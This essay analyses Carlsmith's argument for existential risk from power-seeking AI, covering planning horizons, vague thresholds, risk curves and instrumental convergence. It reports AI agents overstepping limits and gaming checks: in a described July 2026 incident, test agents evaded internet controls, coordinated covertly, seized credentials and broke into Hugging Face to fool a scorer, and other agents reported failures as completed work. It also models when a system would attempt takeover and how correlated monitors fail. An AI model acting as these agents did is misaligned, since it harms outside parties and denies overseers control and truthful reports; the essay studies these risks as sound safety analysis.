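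This depends on the agent recognising its failures, and the agents in Zeng and colleagues' software projects reported about half of their failures as completed work. If an agent overlooks half of its failures, only two-thirds of the stages it accepts will be correct, and the chance that all ten stages are correct is 1.7%.

Other people can also notice the failures. If the agent's checks are perfect but each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the plan, its chance of finishing drops to 39%. An agent working against its operators may not get another chance after a failure, even if it could fail many times at ordinary software work without much harm.

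Error recovery helps in a different way, by preventing a mistake from becoming a failure. In Ord's model, recovering from half of its otherwise fatal mistakes doubles an agent's horizon, and recovering from 90% makes it ten times as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Making agents more useful for ordinary work will therefore probably also make them better at sticking to other kinds of long plans.

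External memory lets an agent continue work that it no longer remembers starting. Many copies of a model can also share the work, so the plan can continue when one copy stops. Copies are less useful where they all have the same weakness. Running GPT-5 a thousand times would probably achieve little on the tasks it failed in every run, unless the copies could learn from one another's attempts.

### The Hugging Face incident

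In July 2026, AI agents used several of these methods at once. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specific flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

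Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could use a shared internal service as a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

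The agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored. They had quickly worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would read a record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI had not set one up, and they could have submitted the answers and passed.

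METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 66 also showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents sought access to other people's systems because it might help them pass a test, which resembles, on a small scale, the power-seeking in Carlsmith's argument. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

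The project didn't need any one agent to last from beginning to end. About ten hours after the main message board appeared, the agent that had started it met a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and passed on its notes. The newcomer went on to send hundreds of assignments to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. Agents also seem to have saved notes on the board because their working environments sometimes reset, which returned their memory to an earlier state.

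The behaviour continued even after the notes were lost. Agents had used an earlier message board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July when it replaced the shared service. By 8 July, agents in the new tests had started another board. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board started the one that became the main board. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the attack. A plan can outlast both the agent that made it and every record of it if new copies of the same model face the same problem and reach the same solution.

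Coordination was often poor. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another volunteered for an experiment that appears to have permanently ended its run. Early theories about when the environments would reset were wrong. An agent also accidentally impersonated another and set off an action nobody wanted. METR believes the group achieved some things that a single long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have, but finds it difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped. By 13 July, the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer.

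The evidence also has limits. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how well they worked together. METR could not rule out that the model was deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public details from the report, though METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

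We also can't tell from the incident how long the group could have lasted against determined opposition. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside cause. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. Some of them assumed the loss of access was a temporary fault and decided to wait. Others had turned back to OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI later paused some of its training. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe.

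### Instances, groups and organisations

It isn't obvious which agent carried out this plan. Each instance (a running copy of a model) could plan and act, but did only a small part of the work. The group did all of it, but nobody had designed the group to be an agent. Perhaps the group was more like a gold rush, in which thousands of people head for the same river because they have heard the same news.

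The definition of agentic planning can apply to a group, and Carlsmith says in his 2025 essay that his discussion applies to the whole of an agent built from separate AI parts. But engineers build such an agent on purpose, whereas the ExploitGym agents found one another by accident. So the better test is whether treating the group as an agent helps predict what happened.

Agents often gave up their own chances of success to help the others. Several ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. They shared discoveries freely, and METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work while contributing nothing. This is much more cooperation than we would expect if each agent cared only about its own score.

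But many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen an answer obtained by cheating and assumed that the scorer would fail them for it. One reasoned that its own prospects might already be close to zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. The picture of a single group agent also doesn't predict the behavior of the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment. That agent prepared a version of its own, then deleted it minutes before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its own task too great.

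The group therefore looks like a partial agent. It had a widely shared aim, a common memory and some division of labour, but its members also had their own interests and no reliable way to settle on one plan. Human organisations are often similar. A company can pursue a strategy for decades even though its employees change jobs, go home at night and disagree about what the strategy is.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* acknowledges that cases in which several AIs have to coordinate have received much less attention than cases with a single AI, and calls this a weak point in the classic arguments about AI takeover. It adds that an AI that has to cooperate with others can expect a smaller share of the power if they have different values. That would discourage some alliances, but it was a weak obstacle in July, because about 95% of the agents were instances of one model and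 a method of fooling the scorer could have helped them all.

AI systems and people can also share the planning. An intelligence agency could use a system that excels at hacking and persuasion but never plans beyond its current assignment. Officials would supply the longer-term planning by choosing the targets, deciding when to wait and connecting one operation to the next. Together, the agency and the system could be dangerous years before any AI system could manage such a campaign alone. This would count as misuse because people would set the aims.

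The line is harder to draw when people keep a plan going but didn't choose its aim. Carlsmith expects customers to want help with goals such as making a company grow over the next five years. A company might give an AI system that goal every morning, along with yesterday's notes and access to the company's accounts. The system might plan only a few hours ahead and forget everything at night. If a flawed idea of growth led it to acquire more control than anyone intended, the company's routine would restart that plan each day, without anyone there needing to know what the plan was.

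## The objection that the argument shifts its threshold between premises

An AI system that can plan only a few hours ahead and keeps no memories from one day to the next may still be agentic enough for companies to want it. If such systems count as APS systems, it is easy to accept Carlsmith's second premise, that people will have strong incentives to build them. His fifth premise says that their power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, which is much harder to believe of such limited systems. A reader who has a limited system in mind for the second premise and a far more capable one for the fifth will find the argument more convincing than it should be.

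Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises this problem for the term "goal-directed" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She is responding to a simpler argument than Carlsmith's, which she assembled from conversations and reading:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
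3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

### Two kinds of goal-directedness

The second step needs a strong kind of goal-directedness. Grace's clearest example is utility maximisation, always choosing whatever scores best on one fixed measure of value. For many such measures, almost any resource would help, so a maximiser has a reason to control almost everything. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if either project could fail for lack of energy, the two would compete for it.

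Nothing physical maximises utility perfectly, because the calculations would be impossibly long. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true maximiser, including people. Her examples all aim to keep one room at 68 degrees. They range from a thermostat, to a system that also controls the windows intelligently, to one that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire.

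She uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that make an outcome more likely while acting even less like maximisers than people do. A robot with a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north", might tidy a house reliably. But it would not look for strange new ways to tidy the house, and nothing would push it to become more like a maximiser.

The first step of the argument relies on three forces that might make AI systems goal-directed. Grace doubts that these forces clearly lead to the strong kind of goal-directedness.

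One is demand for goal-directed systems, since owners want to give a system an objective and let it work out what to do. But if maximisers do great harm when their goals are slightly wrong, users will probably see smaller harms of the same kind first and choose less goal-directed systems. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

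Grace didn't know what kind of system training most naturally produces, but guessed that the systems of 2022 were closer to the reflex robot.

The last comes from coherence arguments, which hold that a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. This does favour real maximisation, but a system that tries to correct itself may fail. Grace imagines one that prefers apples to bananas, ranks bananas equal to oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict between oranges and pears and decides to rank them equally. It now ranks bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

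Even if all three forces are real, they may be too weak to matter. Showing that they exist doesn't establish how strong they are or how much goal-directedness a disaster would require, which are both empirical questions. Grace describes a possible future in which an AI system makes strategic plans to increase Walmart's profits but never considers using nanotechnology to manipulate everyone's brains, because it behaves like a person trying to make Walmart profitable.

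### The same shift in capability

The meaning of "superhuman" can also shift. Grace uses it for a system somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and Carlsmith also uses the best humans as the standard. But the final step of the argument requires a system that can overpower humanity.

Grace illustrates the gap by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a present-day American of ordinary ability. Fetching water could take up Alice's whole day, while Bob can easily buy drinks from other continents. His advantage comes from what other people have discovered, built and organised. Likewise, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. A system slightly cleverer than von Neumann would presumably not have reduced the work to an afternoon.

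There are exceptions. If no human can solve a mathematical problem, humanity can't solve it either, so the first AI system to solve it surpasses both the best individual and humanity as a whole. But people also improve as their tools do. Grace points out that an AI agent that made art would be much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022.

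A low bar makes Carlsmith's early premises more plausible, while a high bar does the same for the later ones. In the table, systems meet the low bar if they plan for short periods and slightly exceed the best humans at one important skill. Only persistent planners that could outmatch organised human opposition meet the high bar.

| Premise | With a low bar | With a high bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | More plausible: some may already exist | Less plausible: nobody has built one |
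| 2. Strong incentives | More plausible: companies already sell AI agents | Less plausible: weaker agents may do most of the work |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | Less plausible: many would never look for power | More plausible: power would help with most flawed goals |
| 4. High-impact power-seeking | Less plausible: brief attempts tend to do less damage | More plausible: attempts can last for months |
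| 5. Permanent disempowerment | Less plausible: people could organise against them | More plausible: organised opposition might fail |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | Little difference | Little difference |

The shift comes between premises 2 and 3. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* also divides Carlsmith's argument there, treating the first two premises as a single claim that future AI will be agentic and strategically aware.

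### Vague words in arguments

Carlsmith could avoid the problem by giving every term an exact boundary, but ordinary words work without one. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of baldness. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but the way we use the word "bald" doesn't fix an exact number of hairs, so some people are borderline cases.

Vague words give rise to an ancient puzzle called the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and by the same reasoning neither do a million. If we instead start with a heap of a million grains and remove one at a time, the same reasoning leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

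The same reasoning would imply that every AI system is safe. A system that can plan only one minute ahead can't disempower humanity, and one more minute of foresight never seems to make the difference. After about five million steps, we would have to conclude that a system able to plan ten years ahead can't disempower humanity either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), most philosophers of vagueness think the reasoning contains a mistake, but they disagree about where it is.

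A precisification of a vague word is an exact boundary for it, such as "at least 180 cm" for "tall". Supervaluationists hold that a sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If some admissible boundaries for "tall" lie below 178 cm and others above it, "a man of 178 cm is tall" is neither true nor false. But "he is either tall or not tall" is true, because every boundary puts him on one side or the other.

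This also deals with the heap paradox. Wherever we draw the boundary, one extra grain will take us across it, so it's false that a single grain never makes a difference. But which grain does so depends on where we draw the boundary, so no particular grain is the one that makes the difference. Critics find it strange that such a grain exists when there is no answer to which one it is. They also point out that "admissible" is itself vague. That vagueness would be a problem for anyone who tried to list all the acceptable readings of "APS system".

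Supervaluationism does suggest a clear rule for arguments, which is to choose a precisification and keep it for every premise. Consider this argument:

- Most men are tall.
- Tall men have to duck to get through a door 190 cm high.
- So most men have to duck to get through it.

The first premise is true if "tall" means over 160 cm, and the second if it means over 190 cm. No single threshold makes both true, so the argument doesn't support its conclusion, even though each premise sounds acceptable by itself.

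Other theories of vagueness lead to the same rule. Epistemicists, for example, think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can never discover. If so, a word used in the same sense throughout an argument has the same boundary in every premise.

Shifts like this are easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Diana Raffman's account of how a speaker classifies a long series of cases one by one. When the speaker switches from "blue" to "green", for example, she also becomes inclined to reclassify the last few blue things as green. Her standard moves without her ever having to separate two neighbouring shades. Some philosophers object that this explains only the psychology of classifying such a series, but that psychology is what matters for a reader who works through six premises and pictures a slightly more dangerous machine at each one.

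### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster is certain of premise 1 and can read "agentic planning" in two ways. On the lenient reading, a system qualifies if it plans for a few hours at a time. On the strict reading, it must pursue a goal for months and search for any effective route, including routes that bring it power. The forecaster's probabilities are invented.

| | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Mixed readings |
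|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 (lenient) |
| Premises 3 to 6, given premise 2 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 (strict) |
| Total | 4.5% | 6% | 18% |

Each number in the last column is reasonable on one of the readings, but the total is three times the strict estimate and four times the lenient one.

The mistake is easier to see with 1,000 equally likely futures. In 900 of them, people have strong incentives to build lenient agents, and in 300 of those 900 they also have strong incentives to build strict ones. The 20% applies only to these 300 futures, so premises 2 to 6 are all true on the strict reading in 60 of them. The mixed calculation applies the 20% to all 900, which gives 180. The extra 120 come from the other 600 futures, in which people lack strong incentives to build strict agents.

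The strict total is higher even though every strict agent is also a lenient one. This is possible because each total is the probability that all six premises are true, which can be lower than the probability of a catastrophe. Premise 3, that safe versions are much harder to build, could be true of strict agents but false of lenient agents in general. If strict agents then took over, all six premises would be true on the strict reading but not on the lenient one. The forecaster therefore shouldn't treat 4.5% as the whole risk.

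Mixing can also make the estimate too low. Combining the strict 0.3 with the lenient 0.05 gives only 1.5%.

A similar error could arise in a survey even if every respondent were consistent. If half the respondents used the lenient figures and half the strict ones, the average would be 0.6 for premise 2 and 0.125 for the rest. Multiplying these averages gives 7.5%, which is higher than either group's answer. To avoid this, the organisers would need to multiply each respondent's figures together before averaging the results.

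### One definition, and agency as a by-product

Carlsmith can reply that he gives one definition of an APS system and uses it throughout. Each credence after the first is conditional on the earlier premises, so all of them should concern the same kind of system. This is a good answer to the charge that his argument is invalid as written.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't guarantee that he or his readers apply it consistently. Phrases such as "significant power" and "reasonable accuracy" are vague enough that the standard could shift, and Carlsmith warns that people may confuse weaker and stronger concepts of planning and strategic awareness at different points in their reasoning. If the definition is strong enough to make power-seeking likely, the evidence for premise 2 has to be about systems that meet it.

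Carlsmith thinks that various self-driving cars do agentic planning but lack strategic awareness, so demand for them is evidence that people want machines that plan, but not that they want strategically aware ones. He also thinks that people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it. For example, writing complex code and playing StarCraft may not have required the high-level planning that people might have expected.

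His other reply is that premise 2 covers incentives other than customer demand. Suppose people want tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood. There are then incentives, in Carlsmith's sense, to make flammable tables, even if buyers would happily take fireproof ones. Similarly, developers could have incentives to build strict agents because the most efficient training methods produce them. Strategic planning could also arise as an unintended by-product, for example in a system trained only to predict text.

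A strong agent could also consist of weaker parts. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's planning. One system proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. The four together might be an APS system even if none of them is one on its own.

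The agents that broke into Hugging Face give this reply some support, because OpenAI never meant them to attack another company. They looked for new ways to reach their goal, which Grace's weak pseudo-agents do not do, so her guess about the systems of 2022 does not fit today's most capable systems. The incident is weaker evidence about the strict reading, because the agents' goal was to pass a test and they worked on it for days, not months.

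If considerations like these raised the forecaster's strict figure for premise 2 from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall probability would double to 12%, even if every premise were read strictly. But Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He says it would be a substantial comfort if APS systems were not uniquely useful for the tasks people want done.

### How much the objection proves

Dangerous agents are possible even though no sharp boundary separates APS systems from other systems. A thermostat is clearly outside the category, and a system that could outplan governments for years would clearly be in it. If people built such a system and gave it a flawed goal, the existence of borderline cases would not make it any safer. But someone who defends the argument by pointing to clear cases of APS systems has to mean the same systems in premise 2, and show that people will have strong incentives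 to build them.

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) think most of the gaps Grace identifies have answers elsewhere or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. They use a lenient standard for goal-directedness, requiring only that a system achieve some objective fairly reliably, and attribute the danger to the difficulty of the objective. A system that can reliably do what all of humanity can't must find new ways to do it, and they expect most of these to involve steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition makes objectives harder. For example, it is harder for an AI system to win an election by placing adverts well once the other party has a similar system.

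Jenner and Treutlein's version keeps one meaning of "goal-directed" throughout, but it depends on developers continuing to build more capable systems until some can disempower humanity. They accept that people probably won't build systems they know will turn out badly, so developers would have to miss the danger or discover it too late. They also ask only whether this will happen eventually, not when. Carlsmith's estimate is for 2070, so their argument can't support his number without an account of how fast systems will improve.

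A more ambitious version of the objection is meant to refute the case for existential risk from AI altogether. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine an argument with two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They argue that the first premise needs a notion of general intelligence and the second a notion of instrumental intelligence, roughly skill at finding means to a given end, which would make the argument invalid. If both premises use the same notion, they say, at least one of them is false.

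Finding two meanings of a word doesn't show that the argument fails on both. In the worked example, a forecaster who uses one reading throughout lowers their estimate from 18% to 4.5% or 6%, depending on the reading, and a 6% chance of permanently losing control of the future is still alarming. To refute Carlsmith's argument, a critic would have to show that at least one premise is false on every reasonable reading. Grace doesn't claim this. She guesses that the vagueness of terms such as "control" and "power" can be resolved without endangering the argument, and concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

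Grace also offers a good consistency check, which is to replace AI systems with corporations in the argument. Corporations pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right objectives. The same three steps would suggest that corporations will take control of the future, yet we don't generally expect them to destroy humanity. Perhaps they are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be dangerous. If so, she says, the argument about AI has to include these differences.

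Carlsmith answers that human abilities limit corporations and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation. The difference is plausible, but it makes premise 2 harder to establish. A company that buys an AI assistant and has its staff check the work shows no demand for a system free of those limits.

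## The six premises restated without a threshold

Nobody has to settle whether that AI assistant is an APS system in order to estimate how dangerous it is. The danger depends on how capable the assistant is, how much it plans, and how well the staff who check its work could stop it. A risk function, r(c, a, d), gives the probability of catastrophe for each combination of the three:

- c is the capability profile of the AI systems in use.
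- a is their agency, which covers how sophisticated their plans are, how much of their behaviour planning drives, how long their goals persist and how well they understand what power would do for them.
- d is the strength of the defences around them, such as limits on access, monitoring, computer security and other AI systems that help people keep control.

We don't know which combination the future will bring, so the overall probability is an average:

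P(catastrophe) = Σ w(c, a, d) × r(c, a, d)

Here w is the probability that the world will contain a given combination, and Σ means adding up the results for all combinations. If there is a 70% chance of a future in which the risk is 0.1% and a 30% chance of one in which it is 10%, the overall probability is about 3.1%.

This formula is a reconstruction of Carlsmith's argument, not one that he uses. His first two premises help determine w, because they concern which systems people will build. The other four concern r. His calculation divides all futures into two groups. Futures with APS systems and strong incentives to build them have a weight of 52% and a risk of 9.9%, and all other futures have a risk of zero, which gives his overall estimate of 5.1%. The 9.9% is an average across systems ranging from those that barely qualify as APS to those that could outplan governments for years.

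### The premises as questions of degree

| Premise | Question of degree |
|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | Which combinations of capability and agency will people be able to build and afford? |
| 2. Strong incentives | How much more useful does each increase in agency make a system? |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | How does the difficulty of making a system safe change as its capability and agency increase? |
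| 4. High-impact power-seeking | How often will systems at each level seek power, and how much damage will they do? |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | How far will their power-seeking get against the defences of the time? |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | How bad would it be if people permanently lost control? |

Agency is more useful for some tasks than for others. Carlsmith notes that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning and strategic awareness, at least at the level of performance AI had reached when he wrote. He expects planning to help most in complex, unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error, such as a political campaign. Each increase in a system's agency might help a campaign manager without helping a translation company at all.

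Developers may also build more agency than is good for everyone else. Carlsmith compares the problem to carbon emissions, which mostly harm people other than the emitter. Suppose four successive increases in agency would earn a company $10 million, $6 million, $3 million and $1 million, and would add expected harm of $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and $8 million. Society does best if the company stops after the second increase. But if the company bears only a quarter of the harm, it will go on to the third, which earns $3 million and costs it $1 million.

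Carlsmith gives several reasons to think that safety gets harder as systems improve. People will struggle to predict a planner that considers options they would never think of. A system that understands what its testers want can behave well until the test is over. Mistakes also do more harm if a system can copy itself and resist correction.

Tests can fail even when the things being tested can't plan. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing during the test. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to slow down at random, so that some still passed. A system that could plan might find a similar trick much sooner than blind selection did.

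The restated premise 4 replaces the trillion-dollar threshold with a range of incidents, from trivial to enormous. How many occur depends on both how a system behaves and how widely people use it. If a system seeks power in one situation in a million and handles a billion situations, it will seek power about 1,000 times. A developer who had tested it in 10,000 situations would have had a 99% chance of never seeing it do so.

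Whether an incident grows depends on what opposes it. A laboratory that notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but a system that has copied itself to an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. AI-run defences help less if they fail together. If three AI monitors each miss 20% of attacks, 0.8% of attacks get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but 20% do when the monitors are copies of one model with the same blind spots.

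The monitors could also turn against the people they protect. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith says it may be possible to keep any single AI system from being able to easily take over the world, but mainly with the help of other powerful AI systems. People would then depend on those systems not to seek power. So stronger AI can both improve the defences and make them less trustworthy.

Premise 6 barely changes because it applies only after people have permanently lost control. By then, it matters much less how capable the systems were when they took control.

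### Whether more agency means more power-seeking

The answers for premises 3 and 4 depend on whether power attracts more agentic systems more strongly. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual case for this proves too little. He distinguishes three claims:

1. Power would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
2. A wide range of agents will pursue power.
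3. A wide range of agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Carlsmith's argument needs the last and strongest claim. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Most people don't even find ruling the world appealing.

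A slightly flawed goal isn't enough to make an agent ruthless. An AI system that put a little too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to enslave anyone. Thorstad says that to be as dangerous as the argument requires, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care about something else enough to outweigh its concern about disempowerment.

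Thorstad also expects goals to go wrong less often as systems become more capable and learn from more varied situations. In one experiment, a simple agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad notes that any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. If Thorstad is right, making systems safe could become easier as they improve.

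But a chatbot's answers about an imaginary case are weak evidence of what an agent will do. Carlsmith argues that a sophisticated system will know how people want it to behave whether or not it shares their aims. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often acknowledged that they were exceeding their task. But they were only trying to pass a test, so the attack supports the claim that AI agents will pursue some power more strongly than the claim that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity.

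In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the link between goals and power, partly in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney imagines an agent that always chooses whatever best serves its goals, but whose goals are random, so no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it wants.

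Suppose such an agent has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a choice between outcomes X and Y, and the right door leads only to X. If the agent prefers Y, which is 50% likely, it goes left. If it prefers X, either door will do and it picks one at random. It therefore goes left 75% of the time. Even without knowing what the agent wants, we can predict that it will probably choose the door that gives it more power, meaning a wider range of possible outcomes.

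Real choices are rarely so simple, because each option usually opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can predict the choices of random agents in every case. For example, one device lets an agent rule out one of three outcomes and leaves the other two equally likely, while another gives it a 60% chance of the outcome it picks and a 20% chance of each of the others.

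| Agent | Chance of a good outcome with the first device | Chance of a good outcome with the second device |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with any outcome but one | 100% | 80% |
| Happy with only one outcome | 50% | 60% |

Nobody can say which device gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goals.

The problem disappears for absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can never do better with less. Tarsney concludes that we can predict power-seeking more confidently if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. The prediction is much weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power can mean giving up a quiet private life. So the attraction of power depends partly on how an agent's capabilities compare with the defences around it.

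Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and Thorstad's objections are strongest on this point. Thorstad thinks that training can make harmful goals unlikely even if there are many more harmful goals than harmless ones. Similarly, someone who sees an old lady waiting to cross the road could commit many crimes against her, such as robbery, blackmail or murder, but a decent person is unlikely to commit any of them.

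All of Tarsney's agents pursue their goals perfectly, so his results don't show what happens as agency increases. The rationality parameter β, which describes how strongly utility influences a choice, suggests an answer. If one of two actions is better for an agent by an amount Δ, the agent chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

Suppose a plan to gain power takes ten steps, and at each one the agent can continue or give up. If continuing is better for the agent by 1 each time, its chance of completing the plan is 0.1% when β is 0, 28% when β is 2 and 94% when β is 5. If giving up is better by the same amount, the chance falls from 0.1% when β is 0 to less than one in a billion when β is 2. More agency makes a system follow its incentives more reliably, so it raises risk when the system's overall incentives favour seizing power and lowers risk when they don't.

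### When seizing power is worth it

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* divides these incentives into five parts. The first is how much the system likes its best alternative to a takeover (B). The others are how much it would value having taken over (V), how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way (I), how likely it thinks it is to succeed (p), and how it would value the result of a failed attempt (F). One simple way to combine them is to say that the system attempts a takeover if

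p × V + (1 − p) × F − I > B

If V is 100, F is 0, I is 10 and B is 50, the system will try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If people offer it a better alternative, worth 95, it will never try.

People already use incentives like these to manage each other. Carlsmith gives the example of hiring a contractor called Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and relies on the law to deter theft. This arrangement works less well if Bob is an expert hacker or is good at avoiding detection, so a defence that is strong enough for one level of capability can fail at a higher one.

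### Three shapes of risk

The same decision rule can produce a sharp threshold or a gradual rise, depending on how much AI systems differ. The table compares two groups of systems, using the values above for everything except how much each system values the alternative to a takeover. In one group, every system values it at 50. In the other, any value from 30 to 70 is equally likely.

| Chance that an attempt would succeed | Takeover risk from a system in the identical group | Takeover risk from a system in the varied group |
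|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The identical group produces a step because none of its systems tries until the chance of success passes 60%, and then all of them do. A step could also occur if every route to power required the same missing ability and the system then acquired it.

If systems and defences vary, the risk is more likely to follow an S-curve, which stays low at first, climbs steeply and then levels off. It levels off because once a system would almost certainly succeed at taking over, more capability adds little risk. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the system would try to.

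A steady rise in risk is most plausible if there is no decisive struggle. Each improvement might lead people to hand over a few more decisions, and each handover might make it slightly harder to take control back. Carlsmith notes that many uncoordinated systems could together cause a catastrophe even if no single one caused it alone. Risk could also fall over part of the range if Thorstad is right that more capable systems learn human values better.

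Of these shapes, the S-curve best fits the systems of 2026, because their capabilities are uneven and their users give them very different tasks and permissions. The curve could still be steep, because copies of one model are likely to make similar choices in similar situations, and most of the agents in the July attack were copies of one model.

A threshold can be a good approximation to an S-curve, depending on where systems end up. Let x measure capability and agency relative to defences, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that

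r(x) = 20% / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))

On the curve, the risk is 10% at level 5, and most of the rise happens between levels 4 and 6. A forecaster who used a threshold instead would put the risk at zero below level 5 and 20% above it. If levels 2 and 6 are equally likely, the curve gives an average risk of 8.8% and the threshold gives 10%, which is close enough for most purposes. But if level 4.5 is certain, the curve gives 5.4% and the threshold gives zero.

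The threshold therefore works well if AI systems will probably end up far from the line or pass through the steep part of the curve quickly, but badly if they spend years on that part.

Averaging the levels before calculating the risk would also be a mistake. Levels 2 and 6 average 4, where the risk is 2.4%, but the average of the risks at levels 2 and 6 is 8.8%. Almost all of that risk comes from the more dangerous future, so a forecast of the typical AI system is little help in estimating the danger.

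If a forecaster believes that risk jumps at one exact level but is unsure where between 3 and 7 that level lies, their risk estimates will rise gradually across that range. Better evidence could narrow the range until the estimates also jump at one level. But if risk itself rises gradually, no amount of evidence will identify a level that separates safe from dangerous.

### Risk that accumulates below the line

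A small risk can become substantial if people live with it for long enough. If AI systems below the APS threshold have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance that they cause one within 20 years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 2%

This would be about as large as the percentage point or two that Carlsmith would add for catastrophes that don't fit his six premises. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true figure for the systems of 2026 could be much lower. A system with no chance of keeping control would still have none after 20 years.

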